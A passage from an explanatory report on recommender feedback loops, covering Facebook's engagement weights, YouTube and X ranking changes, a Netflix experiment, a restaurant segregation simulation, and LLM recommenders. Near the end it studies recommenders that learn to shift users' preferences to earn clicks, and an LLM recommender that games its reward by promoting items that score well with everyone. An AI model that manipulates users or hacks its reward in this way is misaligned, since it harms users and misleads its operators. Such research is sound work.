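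The signal can give false alarms and can also miss abrupt shifts. In the tanh example with g = 0.9 and no push, 90 per cent of a disturbance remains after one round, although the nearby pitchfork involves no jump. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) review cases in which systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and others in which they slow down without an abrupt shift. They also describe real slowing as challenging to detect statistically.

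Researchers have looked for such signals in online and behavioural data, but mostly outside recommenders. *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2013) looks for them in social networks and cites earlier work on tipping points in blog posts. *Detecting Early-warning signals in Time Series of Visits to Points of Interests* (2020) looks for them in data on the places people visited during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic disturbed the system from outside, so the 2020 study is a poor guide to a threshold that a recommender's own feedback loop might create.

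Nobody appears to have published a test for early warnings in a recommender's feedback loop. Such a test would need long records of what the service showed each user and what they clicked. It would also need the dates of every retraining and redesign, because either could change the variance or the speed of recovery without bringing the system closer to a threshold.

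## Sudden changes on real platforms and their causes

Redesigns or faults triggered the best-documented sudden changes on large platforms, which occurred at Facebook, YouTube and X. There is no good evidence that a feedback loop crossed a threshold by itself. The loop still mattered at Facebook, because publishers and political parties adapted to the new ranking and kept changing what people saw long after the redesign.

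### Facebook's new weights

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over passively watched video and news. He presented this as a sacrifice that would reduce the time people spent on the site. According to internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

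Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", earned five, as did a reshare without text. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

A wedding photo with 100 likes and no other reactions or comments would score 100 points. A post attacking a politician would score 220 if it got 20 likes (20 points), ten angry reactions (50 points) and five long comments (150 points). A furious comment would add as many points as a kind one. The real ranking was more complicated because it used predictions of how each user would react.

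Engineers built the first version in just over a month, according to CNN. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the new metric was not a "sea change", because the feed already used likes, comments and shares. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) supports her point, reporting that each emoji reaction had counted as five likes since 2017. The January announcement was therefore the largest step in a series of changes.

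Some effects appeared within months. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Publishers' traffic also fell in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 12 per cent at ABC News, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at the local news site Topix. These figures have no comparison group, so other causes may account for part of the losses.

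In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) finds that a 2018 Facebook update increased homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves. Users engaged more with news they already agreed with, and the update favoured unreliable mainstream outlets over reliable ones. Shaw argues that homophily encourages this kind of engagement, which would give a platform a commercial reason to keep a design that increases it.

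### How producers form a second loop

A recommender can retrain within days. People who post for a living also learn from its output, but more slowly. For example, a newspaper sees which of its posts reach the most people and produces more like them, which gives the recommender more such posts to choose from.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in Harvard's Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that research on persuasion misses how ranking affects what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn what works, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Short experiments could therefore find little change in readers' opinions even while the supply of information was getting worse. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further, arguing that social media's largest effect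 by far is audience feedback on producers.

A made-up example shows how the two loops combine. Suppose half of a party's posts are negative, and a redesign gives negative posts twice the reach of positive ones. Negative posts immediately go from 50 to 67 per cent of what people see from the party. If the party then gradually shifts to making 80 per cent of its posts negative, the figure rises to 89 per cent. When engineers remove the advantage, the figure falls only to 80 per cent and stays there until the party changes what it posts. A sudden redesign can thus start a gradual drift that may persist after the redesign is undone.

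In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the change to Facebook's algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the company heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

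All of these people had reasons to blame the algorithm, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues. That rise occurred over the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, so we can't tell how much of it the ranking caused.

An earlier change, for which there are better measurements, had the opposite effect. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook updated its ranking to show people more quality content from news outlets. Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, found that the concentration of political viewpoints within each German newspaper they studied fell in response by about half a standard deviation, so a typical newspaper offered a wider mix of views. Producers' adaptation can therefore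 improve or damage the supply of content, depending on what the ranking rewards.

Many producers could not easily ignore the ranking. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* draws on interviews with 21 editors and managers at 12 newspapers and commercial broadcasters in six European countries. The frequent changes frustrated many of these organisations, but they still concentrated their social media resources on Facebook.

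### Turning the weights down

Facebook took more than two years to undo part of the redesign. Merrill and Oremus traced the value of each reaction, measured in likes:

| | 2017 | 2018, after a cut | 2020, before September | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Staff had suspected a problem early on, and one warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That year, managers dropped a proposal to value the reactions differently when it was nearly ready to launch worldwide.

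When Facebook finally set the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active as before. This is evidence against strong hysteresis, at least in what the feed showed, because exposure to such content fell once the weight changed. But Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each, so the weight change may not explain all of the improvement.

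The angry reaction also attracted more blame than its overall use seems to justify, though overall use doesn't show how much its weight mattered for politics. The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) points out that "love" had a higher weight than a like too, and that people used it far more often than anger. An internal document from 2020 put weekly use at 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At the original weights, anger would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three sources. But Facebook ranked posts one at a time, and anger and arguments could supply most of the points on a divisive post.

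Another part of the design, which staff called "downstream MSI", probably did more to strengthen the loop. It promoted posts that the system predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Promotion showed those posts to more people, which could help make the prediction come true. In early tests, weakening this feature for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if that would materially reduce engagement.

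Facebook has kept changing the ranking since then. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to share or comment on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that later changes made news less visible on the platform.

Facebook has also reversed some changes within months. It restricted political advertising before the November 2020 election, then lifted the restriction in Georgia a few weeks before the state's Senate run-offs in January. *In Georgia, Facebook's changes brought back a partisan News Feed*, a Nieman Lab article about an investigation by the news site The Markup, reports that partisan content then came back. The feed changed when the restriction began and changed back when it ended, as one would expect of a change the platform imposed.

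### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube's best-known redesign was meant to make recommendations less extreme. In January 2019, the company announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as videos claiming the Earth is flat. People could still find these videos through searches and subscriptions.

That December, YouTube said that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by an average of 70 per cent in the United States, excluding recommendations from channels that viewers subscribed to. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked the recommendations beside videos from more than a thousand popular channels. Conspiracy videos were about 40 per cent less common among these recommendations in early 2020 than when YouTube announced the change. Their share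 had fallen further in the first half of 2019 and then partly recovered.

The two figures are compatible. YouTube counted viewing time, while the researchers counted recommendations to an automated viewer with no history, and their definition of a conspiracy video differed from YouTube's definition of borderline. The partial recovery is harder to interpret. Producers may have learned to avoid the system that detected borderline videos, YouTube may have loosened that system, or retraining may have pushed some of the videos back up. Outsiders would need YouTube's release log to choose between these explanations. The fall clearly began with a decision by the company, which made more than 30 changes to its recommendations that year.

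### Missing data at X

In July 2026, X repaired its ranking algorithm, which had been missing data on "mutuals", people who follow each other, according to Nikita Bier, its head of product at the time. Users' friends therefore appeared less often in the replies to their posts, and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". X made what Bier called a small tweak to show people's posts to their mutuals more often. Hutchinson (2026) remarks in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that this should not have been necessary, since following someone is an explicit request to see their posts.

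The trade press treated the episode as a fault that X had fixed. MediaPost's *X* (2026), for example, called it a coding glitch. But Bier's statement did not specify when the data went missing, how many more strangers appeared in replies as a result, or how much the fix helped, and nobody appears to have published a measurement since. So we can't tell whether the replies changed overnight or got worse gradually as X altered other parts of the system.

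The loop could have made the fault worse, because arguments between strangers produce replies, and a ranking that rewards replies would then promote the posts that started the arguments. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) covers a study suggesting that X's ranking increases engagement by making users fight in the replies. This fits the explanation, but the report does not separate the effect of the missing data from X's ordinary preference for posts that get replies. Restoring the data also changed the ranking, so even a measured improvement would not show how strong the loop was.

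X has kept adjusting its system, and it publishes much of the code. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by a user named Peter Mick, tracks the penalty for posts that the system predicts a user will mark as "not interested". The penalty rose from 43.2 points in August to 47.52 in late September, 52.27 in mid-October, 53.07 in early November and 55.72 in the latest release. The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent and the last is 5 per cent, so engineers probably set the values by hand. X also added labels for posts that fish for replies, which can stop predicted replies from counting in those posts' favour. Mick could not confirm that this was in use, because one switch is missing from the public code.

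### Has a platform ever jumped by itself?

A clear counterexample would be a sudden change that no redesign, fault or outside event caused. The most interesting candidate comes from *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022), which compared engagement with posts by local Republican and Democratic parties in the United States between January 2016 and August 2021.

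In the autumn of 2018, Republican parties began getting substantially more likes, comments and shares on Facebook than Democratic ones. In the first half of 2019, people shared Republican parties' posts 1,684,586 times, twice as often as those of Democratic parties, which had posted more, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). No similar jump occurred on Twitter.

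The change came several months after the January redesign. The tanh model also had a long delay before its jump, but the same delay would occur if parties needed time to learn what the new ranking rewarded. Facebook may also have made a further change that it did not announce, and campaigning for the November midterm elections may have contributed. The elections alone are a poor explanation, since they should have affected Twitter too. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes Reuning as saying that the researchers could not say what caused the change without access to the algorithm.

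The later change looks more like drift. The partisan site Daily Kos, in *Facebook's 2018 efforts to boost revenue elevated Republican claims*, relays an NBC News report that the Republican advantage in interactions passed three to one by July 2019 and then narrowed slowly. If the redesign had tipped the parties' audiences into a second stable state, we might expect the advantage to hold while Facebook reduced the weights, and then to collapse. Because a major redesign came first, this is at most a loop that the redesign pushed over a threshold.

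Two other cases from Facebook don't show a feedback loop causing a sudden, lasting change. Facebook gave live video a weight of up to 600, which an internal document linked to "ultra-rapid virality" for several low-quality videos. These surges were abrupt, but Facebook's engineers set the high weight, and a surge in a few videos is not a lasting change to the feed. Engagement also declined before 2018, and a Facebook data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline and "never really figured out why metrics declined". But that decline was gradual, and people may have been losing interest in Facebook.

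None of the candidate cases on record is convincing evidence that a recommender shifted suddenly to a new state purely through its own feedback.

### Weak loops or watchful operators

One explanation is that the loops amplify only weakly, so deviations fade or grow too slowly to cause trouble. The sleep reminders' effect on the Chinese video platform faded slowly, which fits this explanation. Another is that some loops would have grown out of control if engineers had not noticed and retuned them in time.

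Operators often retune their ranking systems. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list internal documents on experiments with reshares, troll-like comments and inflammatory posts in high-risk countries. One document is a timeline of the company's many demotion experiments from the second half of 2020. A stable chart of what Facebook users saw would reflect both the feedback loop and the operators' changes.

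However, Facebook's corrections were slow, and some did not work. Facebook took three years to reduce the weight of the angry reaction from five to zero. If the loop had multiplied a small excess of angry posts by 1.05 each week, the excess would have grown about 2,000-fold in that time or, more realistically, hit some limit within the first year or two. At a weekly gain of 1.01, it would have grown less than fivefold. The slow response is therefore evidence against a strong runaway loop but is compatible with a weak one. This evidence is not conclusive, because Facebook made smaller corrections in the meantime, including an April 2019 demotion of posts that got disproportionately angry reactions.

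A demotion could also fail for technical reasons. An average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. The usual penalty halved a post's score, which left these posts with 500 million, easily enough to stay at the top of the feed. So operators sometimes wrongly believed they had restrained the most viral posts.

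Correction also depends on what operators notice. Facebook designed a new metric in about a month when comments and reshares declined, but it debated the evidence for years when its own researchers warned that the feed was getting angrier. Operator correction is therefore a good explanation for why there was no runaway fall in engagement, but a weaker one for why there was no runaway rise in anger, which for a while did not conflict with the company's goals.

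The best way to separate the two explanations would be to leave a random group of users on the old settings after each correction. If the group's feeds moved away from everyone else's at an increasing rate, the loop was amplifying and the correction had stopped it. If the gap levelled off, the loop was probably weak. Facebook has run experiments of this kind. It surveyed a group held back from ranking changes in 2018, and it once turned off safety measures for some users, who then saw more misinformation and low-quality posts. The published accounts do not show how these gaps changed over time.

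Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments would miss the producers' loop, but comparing countries would help detect it. Facebook had already begun to reduce the downstream boost in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, before the proposal to extend the reduction more broadly. With the exact dates of these reductions, and records of what people posted and saw in each country, researchers could check whether problems were accelerating before the change and whether producers changed what they posted afterward. They would also need to account for whatever crisis had led Facebook to act in those countries first.

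Outsiders have little data on sudden changes within platforms. Most of what we know comes from company announcements, executives' posts and the documents that the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Redesigns are probably overrepresented in these sources, because companies announce them and employees argue about them in writing. A jump that began inside the feedback loop might appear only as an odd movement on an internal chart, and engineers could correct it without telling anyone. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence against such jumps than it would be if researchers could inspect the platforms' records. The leaked documents may also exaggerate harm, since Haugen and journalists chose which ones to highlight.

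Working with a platform does not fully solve the problem. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues overlapped with temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, made to limit false claims of voter fraud after the 2020 election. The published experiment did not account for these changes, so readers could mistake the effect of an emergency setting for that of the normal feed.

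## Whether more accurate recommenders strengthen the loop

Most changes to a recommender are far smaller than Facebook's 2018 redesign. Engineers adjust the model every few days or weeks to predict each user's choices more accurately. It is not obvious whether greater accuracy strengthens or weakens the feedback loop.

One prediction is that more accurate recommenders strengthen the loop. A model with precise estimates of our viewer's tastes can find the comedies she is most likely to accept and keep showing them to her. If each comedy also makes her fonder of comedy, a better model will push her to an extreme sooner. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the two recommenders with perfect information pushed users to extremes fastest.

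The opposite prediction is that more accurate recommenders weaken the loop. When a weak model has little information about a user, it recommends popular films, and the extra plays make them even more popular. A better model can find less popular films that suit the user, so it relies less on popularity.

### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The largest test of the second prediction supports it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment, as most subscribers did.

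The improvements were routine, and none targeted titles by popularity. Engineers changed the model's architecture, training and input data, adjusted the weight it gave to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and added specialised rankers for particular parts of the interface.

The researchers sorted titles by how often people played them and called the top 5 per cent superstars, the next 45 per cent the middle tail and the bottom half the long tail. The improvements moved recommendations away from superstars, mostly to the middle tail, and plays shifted the same way. The long tail's share barely changed.

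The HHI fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. These declines are equivalent to spreading recommendations across about 6 per cent more equally popular titles, and plays across about 1.2 per cent more. The HHI for plays probably fell less because subscribers also search for titles and continue series they have started.

Viewing hours also rose by 0.37 per cent, plays by 0.62 per cent and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2 per cent. But the average title did not suit people any better. The share of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs-up, while other measures were flat. A likely reason is that the recommender led people to try titles when they would otherwise have watched nothing.

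All the authors worked for Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommender spreads viewing across titles. The experiment compared a recommender with a slightly older version of itself, so it does not contradict the Canadian retail experiment, whose control group saw no recommendations. Adding a recommender can concentrate demand, and improving it can then reduce that concentration.

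Sixty days is also too short to show what the loop does over years. The effects on engagement were stable or growing from week to week, but Netflix kept adding improvements, so any growth may have come from those rather than from feedback. If the frozen recommender was still trained on viewing data from the whole platform, the comparison would also miss any feedback that passed through that shared data.

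### Popularity as a default

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which the recommender defaults to hits when it lacks evidence about a user's taste for anything else. In simplified notation, it gives each title a score of

score = μ + w·η, where w = qd / (1 + qd)

Here μ is the title's average appeal, and η is a noisy estimate of how much more than the average person this user would like it. The weight w depends on the quality of the technology, q, and on the amount of data about the title, d. (This version assumes that the variance of personal tastes is one.)

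Suppose a hit has an average appeal of 2, a moderately popular thriller 1 and an obscure documentary 0. The raw estimates suggest that our viewer likes the hit as much as the average person does, the thriller 2 points more and the documentary 3 points more. Taken at face value, both would suit her better than the hit. The thriller has d = 1 and the documentary d = 0.1:

| Quality of technology | Hit | Thriller | Documentary |
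|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.14 |
| q = 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| q = 30 | 2 | 2.94 | 2.25 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 2 gets the thriller recommended but not the documentary, which needs a q above 20 to outrank even the hit. Netflix's results fit the middle of this range, where the hits already reach the people who want them and the most obscure titles have too little data to benefit.

The viewer's recommendation switches suddenly from the hit to the thriller at q = 1, but total exposure changes smoothly because other viewers switch at other values of q.

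The model contains no feedback loop because the amount of data about each title is fixed. On a real service, the thriller's extra plays would provide more data about it, which would raise d and make the thriller easier to recommend to the right people. The loop would then favour moderately popular titles over hits. This extension of the model is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### What a return to older methods would do

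Zielnicki and colleagues looked at a much larger change in quality. They fitted a model of daily viewing choices to data on about two million American subscribers, then calculated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one:

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
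| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Matrix factorisation is the type of method Netflix used about ten years earlier. The Gini coefficient barely changes, probably because most titles get a tiny share of viewing whatever the recommender does. The HHI mostly reflects the few most-watched titles.

Replacing a popularity list with matrix factorisation recovers two-thirds of the lost engagement but leaves viewing almost as concentrated as before. The later methods recover the remaining third and remove nearly all of the extra concentration.

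These figures are less certain than the experiment's. The researchers used basic, untuned matrix factorisation, which may make the old method look worse than it was. The calculation also swaps one set of recommendations for another without accounting for the feedback loop each would start.

### Restaurants and income segregation

Better predictions can also sort people into separate groups. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used location data from 2016 and 2017 to reproduce the daily schedules of 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from four income groups. They estimated each person's income from their home neighbourhood.

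On every food trip, a simulated resident chooses from up to 20 recommended venues within travelling distance. The recommender stops suggesting a venue for the rest of the week once that venue has had 1.5 times its real number of visits. The recommender retrains every week on the previous four months of visits, and the simulation covers about three years. In a control version, the recommender trains only once.

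The segregation index measures how far the people around a resident are from an even mix of incomes:

S = (2/3) Σ |τ − 1/4|

where τ is the share of her exposure that comes from each of the four income groups. The index is 0 for an even mix and 1 if she meets only one group. If 40 per cent of her exposure is to one group and 20 per cent to each of the others, it is 0.2.

These are the results for Boston, where the index for people's real visits was 0.291:

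| What the algorithm uses | Accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited venues, weekly retraining | Unvisited venues, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Venues with similar visitors | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| People with similar visits | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

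The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the venues people visited appear near the top of the list. In all four areas, the more accurate algorithms produced more segregation. The most accurate one left people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they were in reality, and retraining accounted for about three-quarters of that increase. Under the two least accurate algorithms, retraining reduced segregation.

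At least a fifth of venues lost all their simulated visitors under every algorithm in every area, and retraining accounted for 55 to 75 per cent of this loss. Venues without visitors drop out of the data, as films did in Zeng and colleagues' simulation. In Boston, the number of unvisited venues stabilised within weeks when the recommender was trained once, but with retraining it kept growing for all three years, which is gradual drift. Losses did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy, since the second most accurate algorithm lost the fewest venues and the third most accurate lost the most.

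Calling the algorithm that segregated people most the "most accurate" is slightly misleading, because it is the simplest of the four. It counts where each person has been before and scores well because people tend to return to familiar places. The result is good evidence that choosing algorithms by accuracy can reward repetition, but weaker evidence about sophisticated recommenders. The one neural network the researchers tested, in Boston, had an accuracy of 0.180 and a segregation index of 0.224, well below the real level of segregation.

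The main simulation probably overstates the loss of venues because it assumes residents follow the recommendations on every food trip. A venue that these residents don't visit has not necessarily closed, because tens of thousands of other people in the data keep visiting the places they really went to.

### A remedy that accuracy tests would reject

Weng and colleagues also tested a way to protect less popular venues without replacing the algorithm. It mixes the algorithm's score with a bonus that is larger for venues with fewer recent visitors:

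new score = (1 − λ)·old score + λ·bonus

Both parts run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a busy restaurant has a score of 1 and no bonus, while a quiet one has a score of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.8. At λ = 0.35, the busy restaurant ranks higher, with a total of 0.65 against about 0.61. At λ = 0.45, the quiet one ranks higher, with about 0.64 against 0.55.

For Boston, the researchers chose the strongest correction they had tested that lowered accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. It reduced the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 per cent under three of the four algorithms and rose by about 1 per cent under the fourth. Under the most accurate algorithm, segregation fell from 21 to 13 per cent above the real level.

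A personalised correction worked much less well. It matched each person's recommendations to the share of less popular venues in their own past visits, and changed the number of unvisited venues by between −8.7 and +0.9 per cent. Few people's histories contain many obscure venues, so matching those histories does little to help such venues.

A company that tests recommenders only on past visits would reject the general correction, because the test measures the loss of accuracy but not the effect on venues or segregation. It would also refuse to switch from the most accurate algorithm to the second most accurate, even though the switch would lower accuracy by only 4 to 5 per cent and would reduce both segregation and the loss of venues in all four areas.

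### Why accuracy has no single effect

The Netflix, restaurant and perfect-knowledge results are compatible because accuracy affects the loop in several ways. At Netflix, better estimates of individual taste weakened popularity bias. In the restaurant simulation, the most accurate algorithm repeated people's habits, which strengthened sorting by income. Jiang and colleagues assumed that exposure changes taste, so better knowledge of taste made the change faster. Neither of the other two studies measured whether tastes changed.

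A single improvement in accuracy could work through all these channels at once. If a better model replaces the hits in our viewer's feed with little-known heist comedies, popularity becomes less concentrated, but she watches a narrower range of films. If she then grows fonder of heist comedies, her tastes have shifted too.

A more accurate recommender can also strengthen the loop by leading people to follow its recommendations more often, because it then influences more of the data it learns from. In the Netflix experiment, the share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5 per cent. If loop gain were proportional to this share, a gain of 0.95 would rise to about 0.955, and the eventual effect of a small constant push would grow from 20 times its size to about 22 times. Nobody has measured Netflix's loop gain, so this only illustrates how a small increase in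 the share could matter if the loop were already strong.

A more accurate recommender can therefore either strengthen or weaken the loop, depending on which channel dominates and where the extra accuracy comes from. A model that learns more about titles with little data spreads attention, while one that gets better at predicting repetition may concentrate it.

### Recommenders built on language models

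Language models can use the meaning of an item as well as data on who chose it, which should help with obscure items. The evidence from 2026 is mixed and comes from simulations and tests on recorded data.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that matching recommendations more closely to people's viewing can narrow their political exposure. The study used three language models to reorder the videos in YouTube's sidebar, drawing on 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 Americans. When told only to personalise, the models produced an order that matched people's viewing more closely but offered a narrower range of political views. Two of the models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had already watched such material.

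For all three models, instructions to broaden the range of views and demote such videos substantially reduced exposure to them. The reordered lists were still more relevant than YouTube's own. The test reordered each list once and did not show the results to anyone, so it measured only the first step of a possible loop.

Popularity can also become more concentrated while accuracy barely changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to earn high scores from an ordinary collaborative filter. On Amazon beauty-product data, the number of different items the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. The share of users whose next purchase appeared in their top ten fell only from 8.5 to 8.4 per cent.

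The cause was that some items score well with almost every user, so the language model could earn high rewards by recommending them widely. Subtracting each item's average score raised the number of different items ranked first to 1,830, but the top-ten hit rate fell to 8.1 per cent. The collaborative filter ranked 3,407 different items first when used directly, so the researchers' method of turning its scores into rewards lost much of the variety.

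*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated a feedback loop by retraining several systems over five periods, treating every recommendation as a purchase or a viewing. The recommendations generally shifted further towards popular items. In a system where a language model chose films directly, the distance between two groups of users in the model's internal representation grew from 3.7 to 9.3. An ordinary neural recommender showed much weaker separation, or none. The researchers describe the simulation as a stress test, and the language models were old.

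*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* compares two generative recommenders, which produce a short code for each item piece by piece, with two older types that score items directly. Over 15 rounds of retraining on simulated shoppers, the generative recommenders generally kept individual feeds broader and made users less alike.

However, the generative recommenders did not prevent popularity from concentrating. For toys and games, their Gini coefficients rose from 0.90 and 0.93 to 0.92 and 0.97, while those of the older recommenders rose from 0.57 and 0.60 to 0.76 and 0.91. The loop therefore increased concentration less under the generative recommenders, but popularity was more concentrated under them at both the start and the end.

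### Looking for a threshold in capability

If a loop becomes unstable above some level of recommender capability, researchers could find that level by running the same loop with many recommenders that differ only slightly in capability. None of these studies does this. The Netflix experiment compares only two versions of one recommender, and the restaurant study compares different types of algorithms that also differ in accuracy.

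The closest attempt is a comparison of three sizes of one generative recommender in the simulation with toys and games. After 15 rounds, the largest version was still using more of the available codes, so it could reach more of the catalogue. The figures below are the entropy of the codes, which is higher when the recommender uses them more evenly:

| Position in the code | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
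|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.30 | 5.49 | 6.67 |
| Last | 4.87 | 5.94 | 7.12 |

With three model sizes and one run of each, we can't tell whether the gain has a threshold, follows a smooth curve or is due to chance. In the first position, most of the gain comes between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which might suggest a threshold. In the last position, the gains from the two increases in size are about equal.

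In *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026), Yin, Zhu and colleagues examined three generative recommenders and found that the most popular fifth of items filled more than 97 per cent of the places in recommendation lists. Enlarging one of the models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not fix this popularity bias. They attribute the bias partly to training, which strengthens the codes of the item a user chose and weakens the alternatives. Codes that belong mainly to unpopular items are rarely the right answer, so training mostly weakens them, and a larger model trained in the same way has the same problem.

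Studies with finer comparisons measure only accuracy. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with every increase in model size, but only modestly for items that the model had not seen in training. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a commercial system with up to a billion parameters followed a different curve, and appeared to have a different ceiling, for each type of task. Neither result shows how the feedback loop would change with model size.

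To test this properly, researchers would need to retrain each version on the choices it had influenced, repeat every run several times and start from different mixes of popular and obscure items. They might see no jump even if a threshold exists, as in the tanh model with no outside push. They should therefore also check whether small disturbances fade more slowly in the more capable versions.

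## Systems that could learn to influence their users

An accurate recommender can change its users even if nothing in its training favours the change. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that learned from clicks showed comedy to a comedy fan because she was likely to click on it, and her growing fondness for comedy was a by-product. Their "optimal oracle" instead chose the items that would raise her interest fastest. Jiang and colleagues wrote that rule themselves, but a system might learn a similar one from experience.

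In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) offer a test for whether a system is exploiting its influence on users. The test compares the system with a hypothetical version trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people like. If the two versions would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the original is exploiting its influence. The test also flags influence that people would welcome, such as when a music service starts a beginner on easier pieces.

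### Why planning ahead creates an incentive

Suppose a service shows our viewer one title today and one tomorrow. She clicks on a comedy half the time, whatever she saw before. She clicks on a first true-crime documentary 30 per cent of the time, but seeing it raises her chance of clicking on a second to 80 per cent.

| | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy both days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
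| Documentary both days | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system that maximises the next click shows the comedy today, because the comedy earns 0.5 clicks on average and the documentary earns 0.3. A system that maximises total clicks over two days shows the documentary instead. This choice earns more only because the viewer changes. If the viewer stayed the same, two documentaries would earn 0.6 clicks.

Systems that plan ahead usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ. The documentary is then worth 0.3 + 0.8γ and the comedy 0.5 + 0.5γ, so the system recommends the documentary if γ is above two-thirds. Raising γ from 0.66 to 0.67 would abruptly switch the recommendation from the comedy to the documentary.

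Over a longer period, even a tiny influence can increase total clicks. If the documentary raised her later click rate to only 52 per cent, then after ten more showings the service would have recovered the clicks it lost today, provided the effect lasted and γ was close to one.

The click totals do not show why she changed. The first documentary may have altered her taste, or it may have introduced her to a genre she would always have enjoyed. An incentive to influence people therefore differs from an incentive to manipulate them, although the system receives the same reward either way.

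### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

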